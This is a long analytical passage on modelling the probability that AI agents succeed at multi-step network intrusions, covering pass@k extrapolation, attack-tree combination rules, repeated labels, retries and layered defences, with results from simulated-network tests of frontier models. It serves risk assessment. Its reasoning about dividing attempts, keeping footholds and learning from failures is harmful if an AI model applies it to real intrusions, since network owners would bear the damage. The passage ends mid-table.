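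Pass@k can be estimated directly only for k up to the number of runs per task. For larger k, the tester has to assume something about the shape of the distribution. Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025) compare ways of doing this in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*. The most common method is to calculate pass@k for small k and extend the trend as a straight line on logarithmic axes. They object that the points on the line aren't independent, because they come from the same runs. They add that some suites don't follow a power law, and that others may follow one only at values of k beyond the data.

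Kazdan and colleagues instead fit a beta distribution to the number of successes on each task and calculate pass@k from the fitted α and β. They also give more runs to the tasks that look hardest, because after many attempts the difference between success rates of 0.001 and 0.00001 matters far more than the difference between 0.25 and 0.75. In their main comparison, they made predictions from 10,000 runs spread over a whole suite and checked them against 10,000 runs per problem. Their predictions were much closer than those of earlier methods. The beta shape is still an assumption, though, and it affects the predictions most for success rates near zero, where the data are thinnest. Singh and Singh's warning about extrapolation therefore applies to this method as well.

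The analyst also has to check what a success rate is averaged over, because a suite average describes a task drawn at random from the suite, while a leaf in an attack tree describes one step against some set of real targets. The best test for a leaf would repeat that step several times on each of several networks that differ as real ones do. One attempt at each of 100 networks can't distinguish the three cases in the table, because each case would produce about 30 successes. A hundred attempts at one network would measure p well for that network but give no information about the others.

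Ten attempts at each of ten networks would usually be enough to tell the cases apart. The average number of successes per network is 3 in every case, but the standard deviation, or typical distance from that average, is 1.4 if p is the same everywhere, 3.4 under Beta(0.3, 0.7) and 4.6 if the attempts on each network either all succeed or all fail.

### Zero Energy, a nearly all-or-nothing result

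Results on AISI's hardest simulated network were very similar to the third case. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 1 December 2026) reports that both models succeeded in every completed run and that GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, gives the counts as 12 out of 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 11 out of 11 for GPT-6 Astra. An unrelated infrastructure fault ended one further GPT-6 Astra run.

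The range imitates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI built it with the American security company SpecterOps, and the National Cyber Security Centre helped review its design. According to Help Net Security, it has separate domains for corporate, management and research systems, and its protections include single sign-on, a dedicated workstation for administrators and signed or encrypted internal traffic. The agents began with a connection to the network but no login credentials, and had to gain administrative control of the Windows systems in the research domain. AISI told them the objective but not how to reach it.

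They began closer to that objective than AISI had intended. A misconfigured router let them make connections that appeared to come from inside the network, so they could reach protected internal services without first breaking into the machines on its edge. AISI calls this "assumed compromise", meaning that the test in effect began with the intruder already inside. It plans to test starting positions both inside and outside the network in the next version.

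The misconfiguration was a shared cause of success rather than failure, since it was available to the agents in every run. Other conditions also helped them in every run. AISI had turned off a Windows feature that protects stored credentials, because it didn't work well in the simulation, and the machines had no patches from September 2026 or later. The 23 successes are therefore strong evidence about this network as configured, but much weaker evidence about hardened networks in general. For GPT-6.2 Astra, 12 successes out of 12 put p above 0.78 with 95% confidence, but only for this range and this starting point, so analysts can't use these runs to estimate the probability of gaining a first foothold from outside.

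The results show that repetition may help little when the cause of failure lies in the model. Suppose an analyst thinks an attacker is equally likely to have any of the three models and takes the observed rates at face value. The attacker's chance of success is then 0.67, the average of the three rates, however many runs the attacker makes, because success depends on which model the attacker has. The repeated-trial formula would wrongly raise that chance to 0.96 for three runs. Switching from GPT-5.6 Sol to either Astra model would help far more than running it again.

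The length of the runs may partly explain why the outcomes were so uniform. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run used 73.1 million tokens, enough for many failed actions and new approaches. If a run is long enough for an agent to recover from most of its bad luck, the outcome depends mainly on whether the model can solve the problem at all. The runs' durations seem to have varied widely, so they were not simply copies of each other. The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack ‘hardest’ British cybersecurity test* gives a time of just over five hours for GPT-6.2 Astra, presumably its fastest run, compared with a median of 15.4 hours.

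Models near the edge of their ability give mixed results on a fixed target. Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones, the older and weakly defended AISI range, in 6 of 10 attempts. NIST, the US standards agency, found that the open model Kimi K3 completed it in 1 of 10. Every run faced the same planted attack path, so differences between targets can't explain why nine of Kimi K3's runs failed. The repeated-trial formula is more believable here, and with a per-run success probability of p = 0.1 it gives a 65% chance of at least one success in ten further runs. The main uncertainty is in p, because one success in ten runs gives a 95% interval from about 0.003 to 0.45.

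The two ranges show different sources of variation, and an analyst has to account for both. Peter Haigh of the National Cyber Security Centre said that the newest models could possibly, "perhaps likely", compromise some share of British company networks on their own. If that share is 20% and the other networks have no weakness the models can use, more runs can raise the chance of success against a randomly chosen network to at most 20%. Infosecurity Magazine reports that Haigh also thought the simulated network might be more secure than many real ones. That would make the share larger, but an analyst can't estimate it from a single range.

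### When a failed attempt changes the target

The shared causes of failure described so far exist before the first attempt, but an attempt can also create one. Wei and colleagues call an environment stateful if it keeps the effects of earlier actions and the attacker can't restore it. Their examples include a login page that locks an account after several failed logins. In a non-stateful environment, the attacker can return to the same starting point or work on identical copies, as when analysing a program on their own computer.

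Their model allows only one run in a stateful environment, so they use pass@1 there and pass@k only where the attacker can start over. This is a useful warning against applying pass@k to live networks, but a limit of one is too strict for many targets. For example, a login page that locks after five failures allows five attempts. The analyst can set k to the number of attempts the target permits, or lower p after each failure if the target gradually becomes harder.

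For example, suppose p starts at 0.3 and halves after every failure. The second attempt succeeds with probability 0.15 and the third with 0.075, and the chance of at least one success in ten attempts is 0.49. The first few values are almost the same as under Beta(0.3, 0.7), so a short record of failures at real targets might not be enough to tell which process produced it. Under the beta distribution, the remaining targets were hard from the beginning, whereas here the attacker's failed attempts made them harder.

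If laboratory testers rebuild the network before every run, they remove any effects of earlier failures but keep the features that were there from the start. Their results can therefore show that some targets are harder than others, but will overestimate how much repeated attempts help against a target that reacts. A target that ends the attack when it detects an attempt is the extreme case and needs its own formula.

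An attacker who expects few chances can prepare beforehand. Wei and colleagues describe attackers who gather information about a target, build practice tasks that resemble it and use them to improve the agent before the real attempt. A failure on a practice task uses up only computation, and the practice raises p for the first real attempt if the tasks are similar enough to the target. In their experiments, this preparation needed more computation than retrying, so with a small budget most of the added risk was in environments that the attacker could reset.

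### Agents that learn from failure or vary their approach

Repeated attempts can also succeed more often than they would if they were independent. Suppose a step has ten possible approaches, exactly one of which works, and the agent has no idea which. Its pass@1 is 0.1, but its chance of succeeding within ten attempts depends on how it chooses after a failure. If it picks at random each time, the chance is 0.65, which matches the repeated-trial formula. If it remembers what it has tried and never repeats an approach, it is certain to succeed. If it always returns to its first choice, the chance stays at 0.1.

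Lohn considers a more extreme learner, an attacker that fails its first attempt against every defence but then knows how to defeat it. A tester who measured only first attempts would find a success rate of zero, so the formula would give a zero probability of success for any number of attempts, even though the attacker would succeed on the second.

Real agents fall well short of this, but Wei and colleagues found a clear benefit from learning between attempts. After each failed run, their agent read the record of that run and its earlier revisions, then rewrote the prompt for the next one. This took one extra model call per run. On a test set of 36 challenges, the agent solved more within a given number of attempts than one that reused the original prompt each time. The best strategy raised the success rate from 0.58 for single attempts to at least 0.81, an increase of more than 40%, for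 less than $36 of computation. Wei and colleagues conclude that pass@k from plain repetition can understate the threat from an attacker who uses even simple feedback.

Learning and shared failures can both affect the same step. In the example at the start of this section, an agent that learns could approach the limit of 0.6 in fewer than ten attempts. It couldn't pass that limit unless it found a way in that didn't need the missing weakness, which an attack tree would normally show as a separate route.

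The usual estimators don't work for agents that learn from earlier attempts. Kazdan and colleagues assume that p for each task stays fixed, and they exclude methods in which the model reflects on its errors or repairs code after seeing it fail. Chen and colleagues' estimator treats every group of k runs as equally informative, but the tenth attempt of an agent that has learned from nine failures is not interchangeable with its first. Wei and colleagues therefore counted the challenges solved by the kth attempt in the actual sequence. Measuring this precisely takes more attempts. Thirty independent runs contain more than 30 million groups of ten, all of which contribute to the usual estimate of pass@10, while thirty attempts by an agent that learns may provide only three complete sequences of ten.

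## Combining alternative routes at an OR node

An attacker who keeps failing on route A1 because the network lacks the necessary weakness may still get in by route A2. At the OR node for entry, the analyst has to combine the two success rates, 0.3 and 0.2, into one probability. For any two routes,

P(at least one works) = P(A1 works) + P(A2 works) − P(both work).

The subtraction corrects for counting twice the cases where both routes work. Testing each route on its own doesn't show how often both work, so the results give only a range for the probability that at least one does.

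The combined probability is lowest when the successes are nested, meaning that A1 works on every network where A2 does. Both routes then work on 20% of networks, and the combined probability is 0.3 + 0.2 − 0.2 = 0.3. The probability is highest, at 0.5, when no network is open to both routes, perhaps because each relies on a different manufacturer's equipment. If the routes are independent, both work on 6% of networks and the formula gives 0.44, the noisy-OR value.

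The same limits hold for any number of routes. The probability that at least one works is at least the largest branch probability and at most the sum of the branch probabilities, or 1 if the sum exceeds 1. In the example attack, this puts the root value between 0.06 and 0.10 if the later steps are equally hard whichever way the attacker got in. With more routes, the range can become very wide. If ten routes each have a success rate of 0.3, the probability that at least one works can be anywhere from 0.3 to 1, and noisy-OR gives 0.97.

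When probabilities are very small, noisy-OR almost equals their sum. Bryant (2025), in *Predicting Cyber Attack Probability using Probabilistic Attack Trees*, estimates the chance that a drone system has a hostile insider among its 200 operators. Bryant uses a probability of 1 in 100,000 per person and multiplies it by 200 to get 0.002. Noisy-OR gives 0.001998.

### Which attacker each rule describes

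The maximum rule is correct for an attacker who commits to the route with the highest average success rate, or who tries every route when the successes are nested, so that the best route succeeds whenever any other does. Noisy-OR is correct for an attacker who tries the routes in turn until one succeeds, if the routes fail independently.

Kordy and colleagues describe a similar choice in the work of Yager, who generalised attack trees to include nodes such as "most of these steps". Yager first considered an attacker who can try every available action until one succeeds. He judged this unrealistic in most situations and proposed a second model, in which the attacker picks the most promising action. For an AI agent that can easily retry, the first model is often more realistic. Bryant's method for assessing weapon systems also assumes that OR branches are independent when it combines them.

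Some attackers fit neither rule. An attacker who picks a route at random, with equal chances, succeeds with probability 0.25, which is below the maximum because half the attempts use the worse route. An attacker who can study the network first may do better than the maximum with a single attempt. If each route either always or never works on a given network, independently of the other, an attacker who can find out in advance which one works succeeds with probability 0.44 in one attempt. The maximum rule therefore applies to an attacker who commits to one route only if they choose it by average success rate.

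Analysts sometimes have data on which routes attackers choose but not on how often those routes succeed. In *How hard can it be?*, Nicoletti, Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and colleagues (2024) estimate leaf values from MITRE ATT&CK, a public knowledge base of techniques seen in real attacks, by counting how often recorded campaigns used each technique for a given goal. They note that MITRE doesn't record success rates. An analyst could use such frequencies to weight each route's p, but not to replace it. If attackers make one attempt, choosing A1 80% of the time and A2 otherwise, the chance of success is 0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.28.

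For an attacker who tries both routes, the most useful extra measurement is q, the probability that A2 works given that A1 has failed. The combined probability is then 0.3 + 0.7q, whether or not the routes are independent. A tester can estimate q by running A2 only on the networks where A1 failed. If A2 works on 7 of 70 such networks, q is about 0.1 and the OR node's probability is about 0.37, roughly halfway between the maximum and noisy-OR estimates.

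The choice of rule also affects which defences look worthwhile. Completely blocking A2 lowers the chance of entry from 0.44 to 0.30 under noisy-OR, but changes nothing under the maximum rule because A2 wasn't the best route. Bryant recommends a sensitivity analysis that changes one leaf at a time and compares the effects on the root. With the maximum rule, this analysis would give every route except the best a score of zero, even if the attacker would switch to one of them after a failure.

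### How rewriting a tree can add an attempt

An analyst can often draw the same attack in more than one way. If a is gaining administrator rights, b is entry by A1 and c is entry by A2, the first two stages of the example attack are AND(a, OR(b, c)). An analyst who prefers to list complete paths would write OR(AND(a, b), AND(a, c)) instead. The two expressions are logically equivalent, since each is true exactly when a succeeds and at least one of b and c does.

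The maximum rule gives both trees the same value. The first tree has the value 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12. In the second, the paths have values of 0.12 and 0.08, and the larger is 0.12. The values match because multiplication distributes over the maximum, just as it distributes over addition.

Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and colleagues use the term semiring for a set of values with two such operations, one for OR nodes and one for AND nodes. Order and grouping must not affect the result of either operation, and the AND operation must distribute over the OR operation. They prove that if the values form a semiring and no node has two parents, calculating upward from the leaves gives the same answer as listing and comparing all the minimal attacks, which are sets of steps that succeed but would fail if any step were removed. The usual rules for costs meet the semiring conditions. So do the rules of taking the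 maximum probability at OR nodes and multiplying probabilities at AND nodes, which give the probability of the most likely single attack.

In one example, a thief can get a PIN code from a notebook, with probability 0.07, or by a technical attack whose two steps have probabilities of 0.95 and 0.01. The root value is 0.07, the probability of the most likely attack, taking the notebook. Noisy-OR would give 0.079 because it also counts cases where the notebook attack fails and the technical attack succeeds.

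Definitions of the most probable attack differ. In *A Probabilistic Framework for Security Scenarios with Dependent Actions*, Kordy, Pouly and Schweitzer also include the failed steps when calculating an attack's probability. At the entry node, the most probable attack under their definition would be A1 succeeding and A2 failing, with probability 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24 instead of 0.3.

Multiplication doesn't distribute over noisy-OR, so the two trees give different results:

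AND(a, OR(b, c)) = 0.4 × (1 − 0.7 × 0.8) = 0.176

OR(AND(a, b), AND(a, c)) = 1 − (1 − 0.12) × (1 − 0.08) = 0.190

The second tree contains step *a* twice, and the calculation treats the two copies as independent attempts. The extra attempt matters only when both entry routes work, which has probability 0.06. In those cases, at least one of two attempts at administrator rights succeeds with probability 0.64, compared with 0.4 for a single attempt. The increase is therefore 0.06 × 0.24 = 0.0144.

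With more routes, the increase can be much larger. Suppose ten independent ways in each have a success rate of 0.3, and all lead to the same attempt at administrator rights. The first form of the tree gives 0.4 × 0.972 = 0.39. The list of ten paths gives 0.72, which is impossible for an attacker who has only one attempt at a step that succeeds 40% of the time.

The higher figure would be right for an attacker who enters by one route, fails to gain administrator rights, then comes back by another route and has a second, independent chance of gaining them. The analyst has to decide which kind of attacker the tree describes before choosing how to draw it.

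*ThreatForest* (2026) describes a system that uses language models to generate attack trees, calculates the probability that an adversary reaches each node, and lists the paths with the highest values first. That order is useful for deciding what to fix, but an analyst who combined the listed paths with noisy-OR would give the attacker an extra attempt at every step that several paths share.

### Repeated labels and shared nodes

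The underlying problem is that two nodes with the same name may stand for one action or for two. Kordy and Wideł give an example of each in *On quantitative analysis of attack–defense trees with repeated labels*. Cutting the power to a building once can help an intruder with several parts of the attack. But going through a door to get in and again to get out is two actions, even if a tree uses the same label for both.

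Kordy and Wideł's main example is a thief who wants money from a bank account and can use either a cash machine or online banking. Online banking requires the victim's user name and password, and a $70 phishing attack can supply either. The tree has a phishing node for each, but they intend the two nodes to be one action, since a single fake website collects both credentials. The usual upward calculation counts the $70 twice. With all the bank's and customer's defences in place, it finds that the cheapest attack uses the cash machine and costs $165. When the $70 is counted once, the cheapest attack uses online banking and costs $140.

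The same reversal happens without any defences. *Attack-Defense Trees with Offensive and Defensive Attributes (with Appendix)* (2025) reworks the example to show how the cheapest attack changes with the defender's budget. If the defender spends nothing and the thief has to phish twice, the cash machine is the cheapest route at $90, compared with $150 for online banking. If one phishing attack is enough, online banking costs $80, so a defender who misread the repeated label would protect the wrong route first.

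Repeated labels often arise by accident. *Evil Twins* (Bossuat and Kordy, 2017) notes that analysts usually build these trees by merging parts from several experts, who may not have talked to each other, or by reusing parts from libraries. If a branch with a value of 0.3 is accidentally duplicated, the maximum rule still gives 0.3, while noisy-OR raises the value to 0.51.

Bossuat and Kordy also describe an intruder who wants to get into a locked office. The intruder can enter the building by breaking a window or picking a lock, and must then pick the office lock. If lock-picking is a skill that the intruder either has or lacks, the window makes no difference, because anyone who can open the office can also open the building. But to describe the actual ways of carrying out the attack, the analyst has to count the two locks separately.

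Suppose the window works with probability 0.5 and lock-picking with probability 0.4. If success at lock-picking depends entirely on skill, the intruder reaches the office with probability 0.4. If success at each lock is a separate matter of luck, the intruder gets into the building with probability 1 − 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.7 and reaches the office with probability 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.28. Treating a repeated step as independent therefore lowers the result here, whereas it raised the result in the list of paths.

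Analysts can avoid duplicate labels by drawing a shared step once and connecting it to several parents. The upward calculation still fails, because it computes each node's value only from the nodes directly below it and so ignores whether a neighbouring branch contains the same step. Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and colleagues illustrate this with an attack that needs a or b and also needs b or c, where the steps cost 3, 2 and 4. Step b alone is enough, at a cost of 2, but the upward calculation counts b twice and gives 4.

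Kordy and Wideł prove that repeated labels are harmless if the AND and OR operations are both idempotent, meaning that combining a value with itself leaves it unchanged, and AND distributes over OR. The calculation of the lowest skill level an attacker needs meets these conditions, because an attacker skilled enough to do something once can do it again. Multiplication is not idempotent, since 0.4 × 0.4 is 0.16.

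One remedy is to consider each outcome of the shared step separately. In OR(AND(a, b), AND(a, c)), if a succeeds, the attacker needs only b or c, and at least one of them succeeds with probability 0.44. If a fails, the attack fails. Weighting the two cases by their probabilities gives 0.4 × 0.44 + 0.6 × 0 = 0.176, the same as the original tree. Kordy and Wideł's algorithm treats costs similarly. In the bank example, it finds a cost of $140 if the thief uses phishing and $165 otherwise, and takes the lower figure.

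Peterseim and Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg instead keep a value for every combination of subgoals. In their example of the turnstile and the locked door, this includes a separate cost for passing both, which can account for one forged badge opening both.

All these methods can become slow. Kordy and Wideł's algorithm may need twice as many calculations for each additional repeated step. Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and colleagues use binary decision diagrams, which split the problem on one step after another and merge identical subproblems. These diagrams are usually compact in practice but can grow exponentially with the number of steps. Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and colleagues also prove that even finding the smallest successful attack in a tree with shared nodes is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case.

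### Routes that depend on the same conditions

Two routes can also be related without sharing a step. If both need the same weakness in the network or the same skill in the model, its absence can block both. Kordy and Wideł call repeated labels the strongest kind of dependence between goals and leave weaker kinds to future work.

Suppose both routes need a certain service to be running, and 60% of networks run it. Where it runs, A1 works with probability 1/2 and A2 with probability 1/3, independently. The average success rates are still 0.3 and 0.2, but the chance that at least one route works is 0.6 × (1 − 1/2 × 2/3) = 0.40. Noisy-OR gives 0.44 because it counts A2 as sometimes working on networks without the service, where it can't work.

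*ThreatForest* sets the probability of preconditions to 1. In this example, that would give an entry probability of 0.67, which is correct for networks that run the service. For a network chosen at random, the analyst would have to multiply it by 0.6.

Kordy, Pouly and Schweitzer represent dependence with a Bayesian network, a diagram that records how the probability of each action changes with the outcomes of others. In their example, an attacker can deliver a virus by email or on a USB stick. The attacker first has a 0.3 probability of disabling the victim's antivirus program with a fake one. If the antivirus program is disabled, email works with probability 0.9 and the USB stick with probability 0.4. Otherwise, each works with probability 0.5.

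With these values, email works 62% of the time on average and the USB stick 47%, and noisy-OR gives 79.9% for the two together. The correct value is 80.7%, because the fake program helps one route and hinders the other. The researchers chose the numbers by intuition, so the example shows only that noisy-OR can underestimate as well as overestimate. For attacks by one AI model on one network, overestimates seem more likely, since a weak model or a well-protected network tends to lower the success rate of every route.

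### Dividing attempts between routes

An attacker with a limited number of attempts has to choose between retrying one route and trying another. In a model where steps always succeed, attempting a second route under an OR node usually only adds cost. Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and Stoelinga point out that in a probabilistic model, the second route may be worth its cost because it raises the chance of reaching the node. Retrying the first route may also be worth the cost, and which option is better depends on why attempts fail.

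If all attempts are independent, each attempt at A1 multiplies the chance of failure by 0.7 and each attempt at A2 multiplies it by 0.8, so the attacker should use every attempt on A1. If each route either always works or never works on a given network, repeating a route doesn't help, and the attacker should try each one once.

The earlier case, in which A1 needs a weakness that 60% of networks have and works half the time where that weakness exists, falls between these. The chance that an attempt at A1 succeeds drops from 0.3 to 0.21 after one failure and to 0.14 after two. If attempts at A2 are independent and succeed with probability 0.2, the attacker should try A1 twice and then switch to A2.

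The table gives the chance of entry with three attempts in each case, assuming that the outcomes on one route don't affect the other.

| Attempts at A1 and A2 | All attempts independent | A1 needs a weakness that 60% of networks have | Each route always or never works |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 and 0 | 0.657 | 0.525 | 0.30 |
| 2 and 1 | 0.608 | 0.560 | 0.44 |
| 1 and 2 | 0.552 | 0.552 | 0.44 |
| 0 and 3 | 0.488 | 0.488 | 0.20 |

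In all three cases, the attacker does best by always trying the route more likely to succeed on the next attempt, given the failures so far. This works because a failure never makes a route more likely to succeed. It may not work for an agent that learns, which might need several failures on one route before it starts to succeed there.

The best plan also depends on whether the routes work on the same networks. In the last column, if A1 worked on every network where A2 did, switching to A2 would leave the chance of entry at 0.3. Before assuming that an agent with several routes is much more dangerous than an agent with one, an analyst needs evidence that the second route works on networks where the first doesn't.

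A tree with an ordinary leaf for each route can't show that both routes draw on the same three attempts. If the analyst enters 0.657 for A1 and 0.488 for A2, each calculated for three independent attempts, noisy-OR gives 0.824, which is the probability of success with six attempts, three on each route. With only three attempts in total, the attacker's highest probability of success is 0.657, from using all three on A1. The analyst should therefore first work out the best way to divide the attempts between the routes, then enter the resulting probability at the OR node.

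### When to draw the same branch twice

Drawing the same branch several times can represent retries, but only under noisy-OR. Three branches for A1, each with a value of 0.3, then give 0.657, the same as the repeated-trial formula. The maximum rule would leave the node at 0.3.

Each branch must represent an attempt that the attacker can actually make, and the earlier warning against counting retries twice also applies here. An analyst who has already calculated 0.657 for three attempts should enter either that value in one branch or 0.3 in each of three branches. Entering 0.657 in two branches gives 0.882, which is the probability for six attempts.

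The branches don't have to be independent if the analyst adjusts their values. In the case where 60% of networks have the weakness, three branches with a value of 0.3 would give 0.657, which is too high. But the analyst can give each branch its probability of success after the earlier ones have failed, here 0.3, 0.214 and 0.136. Then

1 − 0.7 × 0.786 × 0.864 = 0.525,

which is the correct probability for three attempts. The same method works for different routes, as with q above, but the values apply only in the order in which the attacker makes the attempts. If A2 comes first, the analyst needs its success rate on all networks and the success rate of A1 on the networks where A2 failed.

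## Combining required steps at an AND node

An attacker who has entered the network still has to gain administrator rights and reach the data. How much retries help at this AND node depends on whether the attacker can retry just the failed step or has to start over.

### Different ways to spend nine attempts

Suppose an attack has three required steps, each attempt at a step succeeds independently with probability 0.5, and the attacker can make at most nine attempts in total.

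If every failure forces the attacker to restart the whole chain, one trial of the attack succeeds with probability 0.5³ = 0.125. Three trials, which take at most nine attempts, all fail with probability 0.875³ = 0.67, so at least one succeeds with probability 0.33.

With step-level retries and three tries at each step, the attack succeeds with probability 0.875³ = 0.67, as in the earlier case of three hosts with three attempts each.

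A fixed limit of three tries per step still wastes some tries, because an attacker who completes the first step immediately can't use the two spare tries on other steps. If the steps share a pool of nine tries, spare tries carry over. Each success moves the attacker forward one step, so the attack works if at least three of the nine tries would succeed. Nine tries have 512 equally likely patterns of success and failure, of which 1 has no successes, 9 have one and 36 have two. The attacker fails in these 46 patterns and succeeds in the other 466, so the probability of success is 0.91.

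This comparison slightly understates how well restarting works, because a trial ends at its first failure and uses only 1.75 attempts on average. An attacker who keeps restarting until all nine attempts are used needs three successes in a row. That happens in 238 of the 512 possible patterns of success and failure, a probability of 0.46, which is about half the probability for an attacker who keeps all progress.

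Extra restarts close the gap slowly. Six trials can take up to 18 attempts, and the probability that at least one trial succeeds is 0.55, still lower than with three tries per step. It takes about 18 trials to match the shared pool's probability of success.

### The example attack with retries

With noisy-OR at entry, one trial of the example attack succeeds with probability 0.088. Three trials of the whole chain, each starting from scratch, raise this to 1 − 0.912³ = 0.24. If the attacker instead has three tries at each leaf and keeps all progress, the probability of entry is 0.824, and the whole attack succeeds with probability 0.824 × 0.784 × 0.875 = 0.57. In either case, the attacker may need up to 12 attempts, three at each of the four leaves.

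For a shared pool of 12 attempts, counting patterns no longer works because the steps have different success rates. The analyst can calculate the result recursively. Let F(i, a) be the probability of finishing the attack from step i with a attempts left. The next attempt either completes the step or uses up an attempt, so

F(i, a) = pᵢ × F(i + 1, a − 1) + (1 − pᵢ) × F(i, a − 1).

F is 1 once all the steps are complete and 0 if the attempts run out first. Since attempts are independent here, the attacker does best by using only route A1 for entry. The recursion then gives 0.89 for 12 attempts and 0.43 for six. The analyst has to calculate the AND node as a whole rather than multiply separate leaf values, because the number of attempts left for the data step depends on how many the earlier steps used.

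Some research on attack trees treats the shared pool as money. In *New Efficient Utility Upper Bounds for the Fully Adaptive Model*, Buldas and Lenin (2013) let attackers repeat failed steps and continue even after being caught and fined. In *Reliable and Efficient Determination of the Likelihood of Rational Attacks*, Lenin (2015) describes how unlimited retries simplify the calculation, because a step that costs C per attempt eventually succeeds, at an average cost of C/p. If each attempt in the example costs $10, an attacker who enters by A1 and keeps all progress spends about $78 per successful attack, compared with about $237 for one who restarts after every failure.

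Lenin also studied attackers with limited budgets and found that their best next move can change with the money they have left, but doubted that the extra complexity was worthwhile for judging whether an attack would be profitable. For an AND node of two steps, a budget limit could change that judgement only if analysts knew the attacker's reward precisely, perhaps to within one euro. The limit affects the probability of success far more. Unlimited independent retries would give the example attack a probability of 1, compared with 0.43 for a pool of six attempts.

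### Adding more layers of defence

Defenders often place several defences in an attacker's way so that one failure doesn't expose the target. Lohn models this with n defences and N independent attacks. Each defence fails to stop an attack with probability p, so an attack gets past all of them with probability p^n. The probability that at least one attack succeeds is

L = 1 − (1 − p^n)^N.

This is the formula for whole-chain restarts. With p = 0.5, n = 3 and N = 3, it gives 0.33, as before. When L and p^n are small, L is approximately N × p^n, so each added defence lets the defender face 1/p times as many attacks at the same risk.

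In one of Lohn's examples, ten defences each fail 43% of the time, and five attacks have about a 0.001 chance of at least one success. Under the formula, 27 such defences would keep that chance below 0.001 against five million attacks. The number of defences less than triples while the number of attacks grows a millionfold, which is what Lohn means by saying that small increases in defences can offset exponential increases in attacks. Seventeen extra defences might not seem like a small increase to the network's users, though, and Lohn notes that each one may slow their work or add expense.

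The result is very different if an attacker who breaks a defence can keep it broken. The attacker then works through the defences one at a time, and Lohn gives the average number of attempts as

n(1 − p)/p.

This counts only the failures. Adding the successful attempt at each defence gives a total of n/p, which is almost the same when p is small. For two defences with p = 0.02, an attacker makes 100 attempts on average, of which 98 fail. Both averages grow only in proportion to n.

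With ten defences and p = 0.43, an attacker for whom broken defences stay broken needs about 23 attempts on average, while one who starts again after every failure needs about 4,600 complete attacks. With 27 defences, the first attacker needs about 63 attempts and the second needs roughly 8 billion complete attacks. The extra layers therefore protect strongly against attackers who lose their progress but only modestly delay those who keep it. Lohn then adds a chance that the defender detects each attempt, since a delay is of little use if nobody notices the attacker.

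### What determines how much progress survives

Whether an attacker can retry one step or has to start over depends mainly on whether its foothold, a position inside the network from which it can continue, persists and on whether the defender repairs what the attacker broke. An agent that loses its connection can soon return to where it was if a stolen password still works, but it may have to find another way in if the owner has changed the password.

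Lohn assumes that a defender who discovers an attack can use records to see which defences the attacker broke and then repair them all, for example by resetting passwords and installing patches. The attacker then has to restart the whole chain, possibly with fewer ways in. A repair might also stop other attackers who rely on the same password or weakness, but Lohn's model leaves this out.

A defender can undo an attacker's progress without noticing the attack. Ballot, Malvone and colleagues (2022), in *Reasoning about Moving Target Defense in Attack Modeling Formalisms*, study defences that regularly change some feature of a system, such as its network addresses. Their version of an attack tree records which nodes each change resets. In one example, an attacker can make an electricity meter report false consumption by intercepting its connection and altering the data. Periodically changing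 the communication key resets the work on altering the data, but the attacker doesn't have to intercept the connection again.

Ballot and colleagues use the term "checkpoint" for a completed node that no defence can reset. Even one checkpoint can help an attacker considerably. In the attack with three steps and nine attempts, the probability of success is 0.46 if every failure sends the attacker back to the beginning. It rises to 0.72 if the attacker permanently keeps the first step but has to complete the other two without a failure between them, and to 0.91 if the attacker keeps every completed step. An analyst can represent such cases by recording where a failure at each step sends the attacker.

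Tests of AI agents also suggest that restarts are less useful when a task requires accumulated progress. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) compared one long run with ten shorter independent runs that shared the same total token budget, using six models released between May 2025 and March 2026. Splitting the largest budget into ten runs raised average success from 0.50 to 0.78 on difficult medical questions and from 0.42 to 0.61 on other expert questions. The gains were much smaller on tasks where the agent used tools in an environment that kept its changes. Success rose from 0.66 to 0.72 on command-line tasks, from 0.67 to 0.70 on software engineering and from 0.63 to 0.65 on mathematics.

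On those three sets of tasks, ten short runs overtook one long run only in the upper part of the budget range. The newer models also tended to gain less from splitting the budget, and some did worse on mathematics. This fits the idea that a restart throws away useful work. However, McFadyen and colleagues did not include cyber tasks in the comparison, so their results are indirect evidence about intrusions.

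Repeating each step can be very effective when mistakes do no damage. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes a system that completed a million-step puzzle without a mistake by sampling at least three answers for every step and choosing between them by vote. Without some way to correct errors, even an error rate of one in a million per step would have left only about a 37% chance of a flawless run. The vote came before each move, so a wrong answer in the minority never changed the puzzle. An intruder, by contrast, often has to act on the real target to learn whether a step works.

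### Networks that are easy or hard at every step

The product rule assumes that success at one step gives no information about success at the next. Suppose that half of all networks are soft, with a success rate of 0.9 at each of three steps, and half are hard, with a rate of 0.1. The average rate at each step is 0.5, and multiplying the averages gives 0.125. But the attack succeeds with probability 0.9³ = 0.729 on soft networks and 0.1³ = 0.001 on hard ones, so the true probability for a network chosen at random is 0.365.

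The remedy is to use conditional step probabilities, which give the chance of completing each step among the cases where the attacker completed all the earlier ones. The first step succeeds with probability 0.5. Of the networks where it succeeds, 90% are soft, so the second step succeeds with probability 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. Almost 99% of the networks that remain are soft, and the third step succeeds with probability 0.89. Multiplying these values gives the correct result:

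0.5 × 0.82 × 0.89 = 0.365.

To measure them, a tester has to try the later steps on networks where the agent completed the earlier ones. If the tester instead placed the agent at a prepared position inside every network, the result would be the average of 0.5 again, because the sample would include hard networks that the agent would rarely have entered.

Lohn gives all defences the same average p and describes this as the cautious choice for a defender. This is cautious if the defences on one network differ from each other. For example, two defences with p = 0 and p = 1 average 0.5, but no attack gets past both. It isn't cautious if whole networks differ, as with the soft and hard networks.

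Dependence between steps can also lower the chance of success. Suppose half of networks are easy to enter but well protected inside, so that an attack's two steps succeed with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and the other half have these probabilities reversed. Each step's average is 0.5, and multiplying the averages gives 0.25, but the attack's chance of success is only 0.09 on either kind of network.

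Retries change the size of the error and sometimes its direction. The table compares networks where every step has p = 0.5 against an equal mix of soft and hard networks.

| How the attacker retries three steps | p = 0.5 everywhere | Half soft, half hard |
|---|---|---|
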